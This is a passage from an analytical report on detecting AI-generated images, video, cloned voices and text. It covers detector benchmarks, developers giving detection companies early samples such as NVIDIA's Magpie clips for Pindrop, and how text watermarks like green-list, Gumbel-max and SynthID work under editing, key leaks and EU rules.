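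Livernoche and colleagues measured how much recent training data helps. They trained the same neural network on three datasets, then tested it on images posted on X, Reddit and Bluesky around the 2025 Canadian election. The test set contained 163 fakes and 1,057 genuine images.

| Training data | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFake, with generators up to 2025 | 86.5% | 2.4% |
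| GenImage, with generators up to 2023 | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Semi-Truths, mainly edited images, with generators up to 2023 | 90.8% | 78.0% |

The test is small, and the researchers may have discarded some of the hardest fakes because they could not confirm that a generator had made them. OpenFake's subjects also resemble social media posts more than GenImage's do, so newer generators may not explain the whole difference. Still, a detector that misses 96% of current fakes has no practical use, even if it did well on generators from 2023.

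The same study partly supports the objection. The detector trained on OpenFake caught 97% to 100% of the images from five generators missing from its training data and 70% from a sixth, Recraft v3, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Broad, recent training data can evidently help a detector catch images from many generators it hasn't seen. But the unseen generators weren't all newer than those in the training data. One of the five was Ideogram 2.0, and the detector had trained on its successor, Ideogram 3.0.

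It is hard to predict which generators' images a detector will miss. The detector trained on GenImage, whose newest source is Midjourney 5, caught 95% of the images from Midjourney 7 but only 9% from Midjourney 6. It also caught 95% from Google's Imagen 4 and 14% from xAI's Grok 2. A newsroom could not have known from a model's name or release date whether to trust its detector. It could have found out by testing the detector on sample images, which is a good argument for sharing images before release even if nobody trains on them.

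Detectors that nobody updates also get worse over time on the images people share. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses 10,866 images that users of X had identified as AI-generated, and the same number of genuine images with misleading captions. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the detection rate fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for the detector RINE and from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free. False-positive rates stayed roughly level, averaging about 30%, so by the end neither detector was much better than guessing. General-purpose AI models that can interpret images also got worse, but by somewhat less. The labels came from keywords and an AI model, but they matched a manual check for 91% of the AI-generated images in a sample.

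Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS have built a benchmark that resembles a permanent version of NVIDIA's test. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* that a fair test needs a few samples from many generators instead of millions from a few. The first version had 250 images from each of 43 image generators, about ten clips from each video generator and speech from 40 voice systems. Its makers found that recognising unseen generators "remains a significant challenge for most detectors". Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2026) ask developers in *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* to help keep the collection current, and Microsoft lists the latest update as spring 2026. If developers sent their samples before release, users could know on release day which detectors still worked.

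### Ten images from a new generator

Letting researchers train detectors on early samples would help more than only letting them run tests, and they may not need many samples. In *Fleet*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much a detector gains from one, five or ten images. They collected images from 64 generators, including 20 closed commercial ones. They first trained their detector, also called Fleet, on images from two old generators, then adapted it to each of the 64 separately.

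Fleet has eight internal channels. During initial training, some come to respond mainly to genuine images and others to generated ones. Images from a new generator may wrongly activate the channels for genuine images. A short round of further training makes them activate the channels for generated images instead. This round also includes 1,000 older images to preserve what the detector has already learned. The table compares Fleet with PLM, the best existing detector that Wang and colleagues tested without any new images.

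| Detector | Images from the new generator | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | 0 | 76.6% | 0.2% |
| Fleet | 1 | 76.1% | 2.1% |
| Fleet | 5 | 84.2% | 2.5% |
| Fleet | 10 | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Fleet had no advantage over PLM with a single image, but led by about 12 percentage points with ten. Part of that lead came from flagging more images overall, since its false-positive rate was much higher. But Fleet also scored higher on average precision, which does not depend on the threshold, with 95.7 out of 100 compared with 90.4 for PLM.

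These averages include many old generators that are easy to detect. For Seedream 4.0, a recent model from ByteDance, Wang and colleagues report that ten images raised performance from 20.4% to 73.1%, which is still far from reliable detection. They also updated one detector for five generators in a row, raising its accuracy on each by 4 to 22 points. The detector kept nearly all its accuracy on the old images, and its accuracy on GPT-4o's images continued to rise after later updates for other generators.

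The best way to use samples depends on how many there are. In *Images as Tables*, Walter, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) give labelled examples to a model that classifies new images by comparing them with the examples, without retraining. This method beat LATTE, a leading detector, by up to 8.2% when there were few examples, but LATTE was 7.4% better with the largest set.

These results weaken the case for a long head start. Adapting Fleet to a generator took about 30 minutes on eight consumer graphics cards, and anyone can make ten images within minutes of a public release, so a well-prepared team could update its detector the same day. Early samples would mainly give the team time to check for false positives on many kinds of genuine images and to get the new version to users. Early samples matter more where a developer's terms restrict what researchers may do with outputs. Livernoche and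 colleagues had to put part of OpenFake under a non-commercial licence because several companies forbid using their images for competing products.

Detectors may eventually adapt without labelled samples. *DEDCA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that classifies each image twice, once by its content and once by faint statistical traces. When the two results disagree, it uses the disagreement to adjust to the images it is receiving. It averaged 92.0% accuracy on GenImage, but that dataset stops at 2023, so it is unclear how well the method would work on current generators.

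### Video

Older video detectors do very badly on new generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven of them on fake crisis footage from nine generators. Their average AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.57 across the open-weight generators and from 0.44 to 0.54 across the closed ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, they caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes per generator, while flagging videos at random would have caught 5%. Two video classifiers in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) averaged AUCs of 0.52 and 0.56 on closed generators. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid found in *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (2026) that leading deepfake video detectors also failed on its newer examples unless retrained.

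Some newer designs do far better. The detector in *EA-Swin* (2026), trained on recent commercial generators, classified 97.4% of videos correctly in a test on generators it had not seen. An older detector, WaveRep, scored between 39% and 54% on four of the same generators. Trapeznikov and colleagues also report "surprising transferability" to unfamiliar sources in the SAFE challenge, which used 13 generators and kept seven of them off the public leaderboard. Detection became clearly worse once the organisers resized, recompressed or otherwise processed the videos.

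A detector trained on many recent generators has a good chance of detecting output from the next one, for both images and video. Researchers have to keep adding to that training data, but today they usually can't add a new generator's output until its public release.

### Leak risk and the limits of samples

Sharing samples is safe mainly because nobody can run or fine-tune a folder of images. If the StyleGAN3 images had leaked, outsiders would have had some fake portraits shortly before they could make their own. Someone might have trained an imitation on them, but it would probably have been worse than the model NVIDIA was about to publish. A leak of a commercial developer's samples could also reveal to competitors that a new model exists and how good it is. Sending fewer images would reduce that risk, and Fleet's results suggest that even a small set can be useful.

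The genuine photographs were in some ways more sensitive than the fakes. Once they are public, anyone can train a detector on them, so they no longer show how a detector classifies unfamiliar images. Roca and colleagues kept their benchmark small partly to make it unsuitable for training, but they still advise buyers not to judge commercial detectors by it because they cannot stop a company from training on the files.

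Researchers who receive a fixed set of samples can't choose the prompts. This mattered less for StyleGAN3, which doesn't use prompts. The weights NVIDIA later released were trained on the same three collections as those used for the test: photographs of people, faces in artworks and animal faces. A current image generator can produce almost any subject in any style, so a few hundred samples chosen by its developer might miss the images that detectors handle worst.

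Some detection methods need the generator itself. GAN-Scanner had to run StyleGAN2 to check whether that generator could reproduce a face, so a StyleGAN3 version would have needed StyleGAN3's weights. Defenders who can alter a generator can also use it to find a detector's weaknesses. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) adjusted a generator until it produced images that a detector was likely to misjudge, then trained the detector on them. One round raised the detector's average accuracy, weighting genuine and generated images equally, by 14.6 points. Two more rounds added 1.3 and 0.7. A fixed set of standard samples could not have given the same benefit, because such samples rarely include these images. But anyone who obtained the weights could use the same search to make fakes that evade the detector.

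## Voice cloning in 2025: early access for detection companies

Four years after giving outside teams early access to StyleGAN3, NVIDIA gave companies that sell voice detectors early access to Riva Magpie, a family of text-to-speech models. These companies could both train and test their detectors on Magpie's speech, whereas the StyleGAN3 teams could only test theirs on the new images.

NVIDIA held back one feature, zero-shot voice cloning, which imitates a person from a short recording. NVIDIA says the cloning model, Magpie TTS Zeroshot, needs five seconds of speech and suits live phone calls and video game characters. A fraudster could use such a model to phone a bank in a customer's voice, and the bank's staff would often not notice. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged genuine recordings and speech from 138 generators. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes but only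 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7% in earlier research.

### Pindrop's tests

Pindrop, which checks callers' voices for banks and call centres, announced its work with NVIDIA in June 2025. Shahbuddin (2025), in *Pindrop Collaborates with NVIDIA to Protect Against Unauthorized Voice Cloning*, wrote that the company was one of "a select group of partners" helping to develop safeguards before NVIDIA released the voice cloning feature. NVIDIA also refers to several companies but names only Pindrop.

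Pindrop first ran its existing detector on a few thousand five-second clips from Magpie, and the detector caught over 90% of them. Shahbuddin credits earlier training on generators with a similar design. The company then generated another 8,000 five-second clips, about 11 hours of speech, in male and female voices and several languages. It added the kinds of noise and compression its customers encounter in call centres, on social media and in video calls. After retraining on these clips, the detector caught 99.2%.

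Shahbuddin doesn't say whether the 99.2% comes from clips the detector had not trained on, or how much of the gain came from the added noise and compression. It is also unclear how many of the clips were clones. NVIDIA listed the cloning model as English-only at the time, so the clips in other languages may have come from Magpie's multilingual model, which speaks in preset voices.

Pindrop also reports "false accept rates" below 1% before and after retraining. Shahbuddin defines a false accept as a synthetic clip that the detector classifies as genuine. If the detector labels every clip either fake or genuine, these rates contradict the first result, because a detector that catches just over 90% of fakes must label nearly 10% of them genuine.

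A third label, "inconclusive", might explain the discrepancy. In *Accurately Detect Deepfakes from OpenAI's Voice Engine* (Khoury, 2024), Pindrop's detector labelled 0.14% of fakes as genuine and another 1.63% as inconclusive. If Pindrop counted the Magpie clips in the same way, the detector may have found many of them inconclusive at first. In that case, Pindrop has published no false-positive rate for this test. The other possibility is that Shahbuddin defined the false-positive rate incorrectly and meant the share of genuine speech that the detector flags.

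### A million phone calls

Assume that Pindrop did mean the false-positive rate, and that the rate is exactly 1%. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, and 1,000 of them use cloned voices, all made with Magpie.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clones caught | 900 | 992 |
| Clones missed | 100 | 8 |
| Genuine callers flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flagged calls that are clones | 8.3% | 9.0% |

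Retraining prevents 92 clones from getting through, a large gain if each one could empty an account. But the number of false alarms stays the same, and about ten in eleven flagged callers are still genuine. If staff spend two minutes on an extra security check for each false alarm, the checks take 333 hours in total, which a large bank might well accept.

False alarms do more harm where the detector's verdict is final. A newsroom, for example, can't ask a politician in a leaked recording to answer a security question. Sarah Barrington, a forensics researcher at Berkeley, told Michigan Public (2024) that if people label genuine political recordings as fake, "we lose trust in everything."

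A better detector might also let the bank raise the threshold and still catch most clones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bank would wrongly flag 999 callers, and about half the flagged calls would be clones. Pindrop's figures don't show whether its retrained detector could do this.

Reducing false positives usually takes a wide variety of genuine speech, which a generator's developer is not especially well placed to supply. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) found that most test collections lack this variety, often containing only clean recordings of people reading aloud. It proposes testing detectors against several kinds of genuine speech separately, and its own comparison covers nine kinds and more than 150 generators. Pindrop already works with call-centre audio, and probably learns more about false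 positives from its customers than from NVIDIA.

The example also exaggerates the gain because all of its clones come from Magpie. If only 50 of the 1,000 did, retraining would reduce the number of missed Magpie clones from five to fewer than one, and might not help detect the other 950.

Training a detector on one generator might even make speech from other generators harder to detect. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) retrained several detectors on speech from FOICE, a system that invents a voice to match a face. The detectors became much better at detecting FOICE, but often worse at detecting speech from generators they had not trained on. Pindrop has published no figures on how its Magpie training affected its detection of speech from other generators.

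### What companies can do without early access

A year earlier, Pindrop had tried to assess a voice generator without early access. In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could also clone a voice from a short recording, but published only 17 samples. Pindrop's customers wanted to know whether its detector would work on Voice Engine. Khoury reported similar accuracy on the samples but considered them too few to support a conclusion. A detector that catches 90% of fakes would catch all 17 about one time in six.

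Pindrop therefore tested 10,000 clips it had made with OpenAI's older, public speech models. The detector caught 98.23% of them without training on any OpenAI voices. Khoury thought it would do about as well on Voice Engine if OpenAI had reused the same technology, and expected it to catch more than 99% after retraining. In that case, early access would have added about one percentage point, compared with up to nine for Magpie. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the gain for Voice Engine would be closer to one point or nine. Khoury asked the company to release a representative set of samples, and a few thousand clips would have been enough to find out.

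Academics can do similar work once a voice service is public. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested a detector on 5,000 clips from each of nine commercial services, half in English and half in Chinese. Training on a wider variety of generators raised the detection rate for MiniMax, one of the nine services, from 76.5% to 91.9%. The team needed no special agreement, but it had to wait for the services' public release.

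### Magpie's cloning feature since 2025

The trade press expected NVIDIA to release the cloning feature soon after Pindrop's tests. Biometric Update's *Pindrop collaboration allows Nvidia to rein in zero-shot cloning feature* expressed doubt that the feature had much practical use beyond fraud. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) extended the cloning model from English to 12 languages, but in November NVIDIA (2026) still required users to apply for access. NVIDIA has also removed cloning from the version of Magpie whose weights anyone can download, "for security reasons" according to its *magpie_tts_multilingual_357m*. People can try cloning on a hosted page, *magpie-tts-zeroshot*, where NVIDIA asks them for a recording of the speaker consenting.

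Seventeen months after Pindrop's announcement, NVIDIA has not released Magpie without restrictions, so we can't yet judge Pindrop's preparations against an unrestricted release. Pindrop's head start has lasted much longer than the few months OpenAI's GPT-2 partners had, but few fraudsters are likely to be using Magpie. They can use other tools, including open-weight cloning models such as F5-TTS and Chatterbox. NVIDIA's restrictions may have done more than Pindrop's retraining to prevent fraud with Magpie.

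Magpie's speech now also carries Perth, an inaudible watermark from Resemble AI that users can't turn off (*PerTh Watermarker*). The watermark makes ordinary Magpie clips easier to identify, but it could spoil samples meant for training detectors. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) warns that a detector can learn to recognise a watermark instead of the synthetic voice. Such a detector might miss clips that have lost the mark. A developer that gives researchers early samples should therefore include some without the watermark.

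### Reality Defender's data deals

Reality Defender, another detection company, announced agreements with several developers of voice generators around the same time. Only one of the three agreements from 2025 clearly involves access before release.

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | What Reality Defender receives | Before public release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | March | 295 hours of speech, with data from "existing and future models" | Unclear for future models |
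| PlayAI | April | Use of existing and future models | Unclear for future models |
| Hume AI | August | "Early access" to voice models | Yes, but the head start is unknown |

The ElevenLabs deal is the only one with published figures. In ElevenLabs' *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender*, Reality Defender, the detection company, says that ElevenLabs speech makes up about 20% of its training data, which implies a total of roughly 1,500 hours. The deal covers eight languages. Reality Defender calls the effect on its detectors "transformative" but gives no detection rate or false-positive rate from before or after the deal.

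Much of that material could have come from models already on the market. Reality Defender says ElevenLabs' user-friendly interface let it generate data at least ten times faster than on other platforms. That speed is useful for building a broad training set, and permission to train on the output may be valuable too. But neither gives Reality Defender a head start, and the promise of data from future models has no delivery date.

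The agreement with PlayAI has the same ambiguity. Colman's *Reality Defender Partners with PlayAI to Combat Voice Deepfakes* promises that Reality Defender can use PlayAI's "existing and future" models, but gives no dates or results. Three months later, Meta bought PlayAI and hired its whole team, according to Bloomberg's *Meta acquires voice AI startup PlayAI, continuing to add talent* (2025). A promise about future models may mean little after such a sale unless the contract binds the new owner.

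Reality Defender's deal with Hume AI was explicitly meant to prepare for new voices. Reality Defender (2025) said early access would help it handle sophisticated fakes "before they become widespread". The announcement doesn't give the number of samples, the length of the head start or the detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the deal improved detection.

### Independent tests of the two companies

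Podonos, a company that evaluates voice technology, has tested both Pindrop and Reality Defender. Its test set contains 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half synthetic, and Podonos keeps the correct labels secret. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes the set in detail. The synthetic clips come from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. The table combines results from that source with those in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

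| Detector | Fakes missed | Genuine speech wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Resemble AI DETECT-3B Omni | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Pindrop | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Reality Defender | 3.6% | 53.7% |

At Pindrop's error rates, the bank in the earlier example would miss 37 clones and wrongly flag about 62,000 genuine callers. But the genuine speech in this test comes from three public collections of clean recordings, while Pindrop designs its product for phone calls. Podonos has made versions of the clips that imitate phone lines but has not published results for them.

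Reality Defender missed few fakes but flagged more than half of the genuine clips as fake, even though it declined to judge 17.2% of the files, including all those shorter than 1.5 seconds. More synthetic speech from partners is unlikely to fix these false alarms. The detector's threshold may have been poorly chosen for this kind of recording. Reality Defender has performed much better on images and video. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tested commercial tools on political deepfakes in those media, it was the most accurate, classifying 93.5% of items correctly, but that result doesn't show how well it detects fake voices.

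The Podonos ranking also has weaknesses. Podonos ran Reality Defender's detector itself, but most companies now run their own detectors and submit the answers. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which took first place in October 2026, and Resemble AI has used Podonos to evaluate one of its voice generators. Pindrop's and Reality Defender's scores date from the first half of 2026, so they may understate what the companies can do now. Even so, results scored against labels held by an outsider are better evidence than a vendor's figures from its own test set. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* notes that vendors' own accuracy figures cluster around 99% and can't be compared.

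### Choosing who gets access

A developer that gives early access to only a few detection companies puts their rivals at a disadvantage. A bank might choose Pindrop because Pindrop has already trained on a forthcoming model, even if a competitor has the better detector overall. At least ten companies scored higher than Pindrop in the October 2026 ranking, so reputation is a poor guide. Microsoft makes similar choices when it decides which security companies to warn early about flaws in its software. The choice is especially awkward for voice models because some detection companies also make generators. To treat Resemble AI like Pindrop, NVIDIA would have to show an unreleased model to a competitor.

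Nothing published suggests that these deals are strictly exclusive. NVIDIA has partners besides Pindrop, and the voice company Respeecher works with both Reality Defender and Pindrop. But the developers apparently choose their partners privately, without an open application process or published criteria.

Academics without early access have to rely on public data, which can be out of date. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that widely used public test sets contain no speech from the latest generators of 2024 and 2025. In June 2026, all nine open-source detectors in the Podonos test scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, not far from guessing. Some had trained on newer academic collections, so recent data alone may not be enough. But a public detector from Pella Research, whose weights anyone can download, later reached 95.8%.

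Few newsrooms would train their own detector. DW Innovation, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, tested three free tools and concluded that journalists still lack a dependable tool for detecting synthetic voices. Early access for Pindrop or Reality Defender helps journalists only if those companies offer them the improved detector at a price they can afford. The announcements of the Magpie, ElevenLabs, PlayAI and Hume AI deals contain no such commitment.

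Both companies also have a conflict of interest in reporting the results. Pindrop gains training data and a selling point, and NVIDIA gains evidence that it is acting responsibly. Neither has much reason to publish a disappointing result, and a detection company that did so might worry about losing access to the next model. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners limited the grounds on which OpenAI could block a paper, but NVIDIA and Pindrop have not published comparable terms.

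The best argument for giving companies early access is that they can use it quickly. Pindrop's technology already protects banks, insurers and large call centres, so one retrained detector can reach many of them at once. An academic team would first have to find someone to turn its work into a reliable product. A company can also make its detector harder for evaders to study by offering it only to vetted customers through a secured service, one of the more closed levels of access that Stray and colleagues describe.

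That is a good reason to include companies, but not to exclude everyone else. Pindrop retrained its detector on 11 hours of audio, which a developer could easily also send to a dozen universities and rival companies. As with the StyleGAN3 images, a leak would do little harm if all the speakers had consented. The developer could also give an outside tester genuine phone recordings and separate clips that no recipient had trained on. The tester could then publish each detector's misses and false alarms before the model's release.

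## Text watermarks in 2026: who holds the key and who may use the detector

Pindrop needed thousands of Magpie clips before its detector caught nearly all of the model's speech. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the developer put into the output, so it can work on a new model from the first day, without thousands of new samples, if the developer keeps the same method and key. Several large AI companies introduced text watermarks in 2026, mainly because European law now requires them to mark generated text. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their keys secret and let only selected outsiders use their text detectors.

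### How a green-list watermark works

The easiest scheme to follow is the green-list method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed in 2023. The probabilities from which a language model picks each token come from scores, and the watermark changes those scores just before the pick:

1. A program combines the secret key with the preceding token, or the last few tokens. It feeds the result into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
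2. The function splits the model's vocabulary into a green half and a red half.
3. The program adds a small amount, δ, to the score of every green token, so the model becomes slightly more likely to pick one.
4. At the next position the preceding tokens are different, so the function splits the vocabulary differently.

Suppose a model has written "The soup was hot and" and considers "salty" and "thick" equally likely to come next. If only "thick" is green, its new probability is

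e^δ / (e^δ + 1)

With δ = 0.62, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 65%. Either word fits the sentence, so readers don't notice the change. After a different phrase, "salty" might be the green word.

The watermark has little effect where one token is far more likely than any other. After "2 + 2 =", the token "4" might have a probability of 99%. Even if "4" is red and every alternative is green, the same δ only lowers its probability to about 98%. This keeps the text accurate but leaves very little for a detector to find in sums, quotations and most computer code. A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect and harder to remove, but it also leads to unnatural word choices (tianpan.co, 2026).

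To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the split at every position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without the key will hit green about half the time by luck. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

An unmarked text of 200 tokens would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has z = 30/7.07 = 4.2, and only about one in 75,000 unmarked texts would have at least that many. To keep the false-positive rate just under 1%, the detector would flag any 200-token text with at least 117 green tokens. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so a detector should ignore repeated phrases to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

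Longer texts give much clearer results. If 65% of the tokens are green, z is 3 for a text of 100 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 6 for 400.

Editing weakens the mark quickly because a token's colour depends on the tokens before it. Suppose someone randomly replaces a quarter of the tokens in a text that had 130 green ones. If the split depends on one preceding token, a token and the one before it both survive only 56% of the time (0.75²). The expected number of green tokens falls to about 117, and the detector catches roughly half of such texts. If the split depends on four preceding tokens, a token and the four before it all survive only 24% of the time, the expected number falls to 107, and the detector catches about one in ten. A shorter context withstands editing better but makes it easier for an outsider to work out the split by studying many outputs.

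### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

The green-list method makes some words appear more often than they otherwise would. Newer methods leave the model's word probabilities unchanged and change only the source of the random numbers used to pick each word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces these newer methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

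In Aaronson's version, also known as Gumbel-max sampling, the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives a candidate the probability p, the program picks the candidate with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

Averaged over all possible keys, this rule picks each token with exactly probability p. But the tokens it picks tend to have high values of r, and the detector checks for this by summing −ln(1 − r) over the whole text. In text unrelated to the key, each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text, a choice between two equally likely tokens contributes 1.5 on average, while a token the model was certain of still contributes 1. A marked text of 200 even choices would average 300, while an unmarked text of the same length would average 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. The gap is smaller in real text because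 many tokens are nearly certain.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, chooses each token through a kind of knockout tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and uses the key to give each one a new pseudorandom number in every round. Candidates with higher numbers tend to advance, and the winner becomes the next token. The detector combines the numbers for the tokens in the text. According to Anthropic, which uses a version of the method for Claude, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between those answers and unwatermarked ones.

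Whichever method a developer uses, a detected mark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. If Claude corrects only the grammar, it may change too little for the detector to find a mark.

### What a leaked key permits

Someone with the key to a green-list watermark can tell which words in a text carry the mark. This makes the mark much easier to remove, because they know which words to change and can check the result privately. Without the key, they would have to rewrite far more of the text without knowing whether they had changed enough.

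A leaked key also makes forgery possible. Someone could put the mark into a text the model never produced, perhaps to make a student look dishonest, discredit a genuine document or blame the developer for something harmful. Removal affects only the texts that people alter, but forgery casts doubt on every positive result. The one-in-75,000 chance of a false match in the earlier example assumes that the writer doesn't know the key, and nobody can say what the chance is once the key is public.

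Anthropic says neither its key nor its watermark contains anything that identifies a person, an organisation or a chat, so a leak would not expose its users.

A detector API keeps the key secret, and its operator can limit an evader's repeated attempts. A yes-or-no answer also reveals less than a precise score. The score shows an evader whether each edit brought the text closer to escaping detection, and it could also help someone train a generator to avoid detection.

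But researchers also learn less from a yes or no. With scores for each token, they can study why a detector fails and sometimes improve on it. In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral ran its new detector, TextOrca, on the token scores of a different watermark, TextSeal. TextOrca caught more of the marked texts than TextSeal's official detector did. Outsiders could not do the same for a watermark they can only check through a yes-or-no service.

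### Several keys, new keys and public checks

A developer that uses several keys can limit what any one of them exposes. Mistral's Keyrings method uses several sets of keys, but its purpose is to make answers more varied. With a single key, a Gumbel-max watermark makes the same choice whenever the preceding words are the same, so repeated prompts produce answers that are too alike. Keyrings secretly selects one set of keys for each request. Mistral tested it with up to 64 sets.

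If one set of keys leaked, forgers could use only that set, and text marked with the others would remain harder to alter. This helps only if the developer stores the sets separately, so that a thief can't copy them all at once. More keys also raise the chance of a false positive. A detector that tried 64 unrelated keys, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would wrongly flag about 6% of unmarked texts unless it used a stricter threshold for each key.

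Replacing a leaked key protects only future text, because anyone who has the old key can still forge text that appears to predate the replacement. A match with the old key would remain good evidence only for texts that can be shown to have existed before the leak. A leak before the model's release does less damage if the developer notices it before launch, because no public text carries the watermark yet and the developer can launch with a new key.

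Cryptographers have proposed text watermarks that anyone can check but only the developer can create. The watermark is a digital signature hidden in the model's word choices. Creating the signature requires the developer's private key, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Researchers would need no special permission to check for the watermark, and the developer would not have to worry about the checking key leaking, since it would already be public.

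However, editing easily breaks signatures. A signature is typically hundreds of bits long, and the detector must recover every bit from the text. Error-correcting codes can repair some damage, but they require even more text. Public checking also doesn't prevent removal, since anyone can keep editing the text until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

All the watermarks described so far depend on the program that picks each token. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with a different program and leave the mark out. One proposal for open-weight models therefore puts the mark into the weights. In the model's last layer, the developer adds a small random number to each neuron's bias, a constant that shifts the neuron's output. The list of these numbers is the key, and a detector can look for traces of them in the model's text.

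Early access to weights could undermine that design. If the developer gave researchers a copy without the watermark, anyone holding both that copy and the public one could subtract one set of biases from the other and recover the key. To prevent this, the developer would have to send researchers the watermarked version.

### What the companies do in late 2026

Anthropic watermarks text from supported Claude models worldwide, including text that customers get through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company would consider limiting the watermark to particular regions but has not found a lasting way to do so. As of its latest list, it had also added the watermark to many models released before August 2026. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if users change the sampling settings.

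Anthropic's text detector is still in "private preview". *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups among the eligible organisations, which apply through a form. Some businesses can also use the detector to meet their own legal duties, and Anthropic plans to widen access. Neither of Anthropic's two pages on the subject gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how well the detector works.

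OpenAI marks text in fewer places but has published more about performance. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026), OpenAI says text watermarking and detection still have significant limitations. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and API customers anywhere could turn on the mark for certain models. Most ChatGPT text outside the EU therefore remains unmarked.

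Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's text detector, and the company approves them case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. OpenAI has kept it off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives.

The watermark itself, textGrain, works much better on long passages than on short ones. OpenAI tested the detector at a target false-positive rate of 1%:

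| Text | Share of marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Mathematics | "Substantially lower" |
| After changes to 25% of the words | 17% |

The last figure matters most for schools and publishers, because people often revise what a chatbot gives them. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 short answers, and 100 of them contain marked ChatGPT text in which students have changed a quarter of the words. The detector would flag 17 of those 100 answers and nine of the other 900, so about a third of the flagged students would have done nothing wrong. If the 100 students had instead handed in 200-token answers unchanged, the detector would have flagged about 80 of them, along with the same nine.

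OpenAI already lets the public check images and audio with a web tool, described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The tool looks for an invisible SynthID watermark and for signed metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. The company opened it for images in May 2026 and added audio and an API at the end of July. A picture has far more room for a hidden pattern than a paragraph, and resizing a picture disturbs the pattern less than rewriting a paragraph does. If the tool finds neither signal, it doesn't report that the file came from somewhere else.

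Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has released the text version as open-source software, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Any researcher can now choose a key, mark text from an open-weight model and test how well the mark survives paraphrasing or translation, although the release doesn't reveal the keys that Google or Anthropic use. OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source. Much of the research on these methods can therefore be done without privileged access to a developer's model.

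Mistral reports that Keyrings and TextOrca detect 91% to 95% of marked 256-token responses at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. That target is ten times stricter than OpenAI's, but the companies used different texts, so their detection rates are not directly comparable. In Mistral's own comparison, its method beat comparable versions of SynthID-Text, textGrain and an updated TextSeal. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. These comparisons, like the voice detection companies' own accuracy figures, would be more convincing if an outsider had run them.

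### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. In June the Commission published a code on how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) calls the code voluntary, although the law itself is binding. Anthropic, which signed in July, puts the number of signatories at around 190.

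The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses "will" for measures that are mandatory for signatories and "may" or "encouraged" for optional ones. Images, audio and video normally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The code exempts very short text but calls for a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens, while allowing for it to be less reliable than on very long text. At about 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector misses one in five unedited psychology passages.

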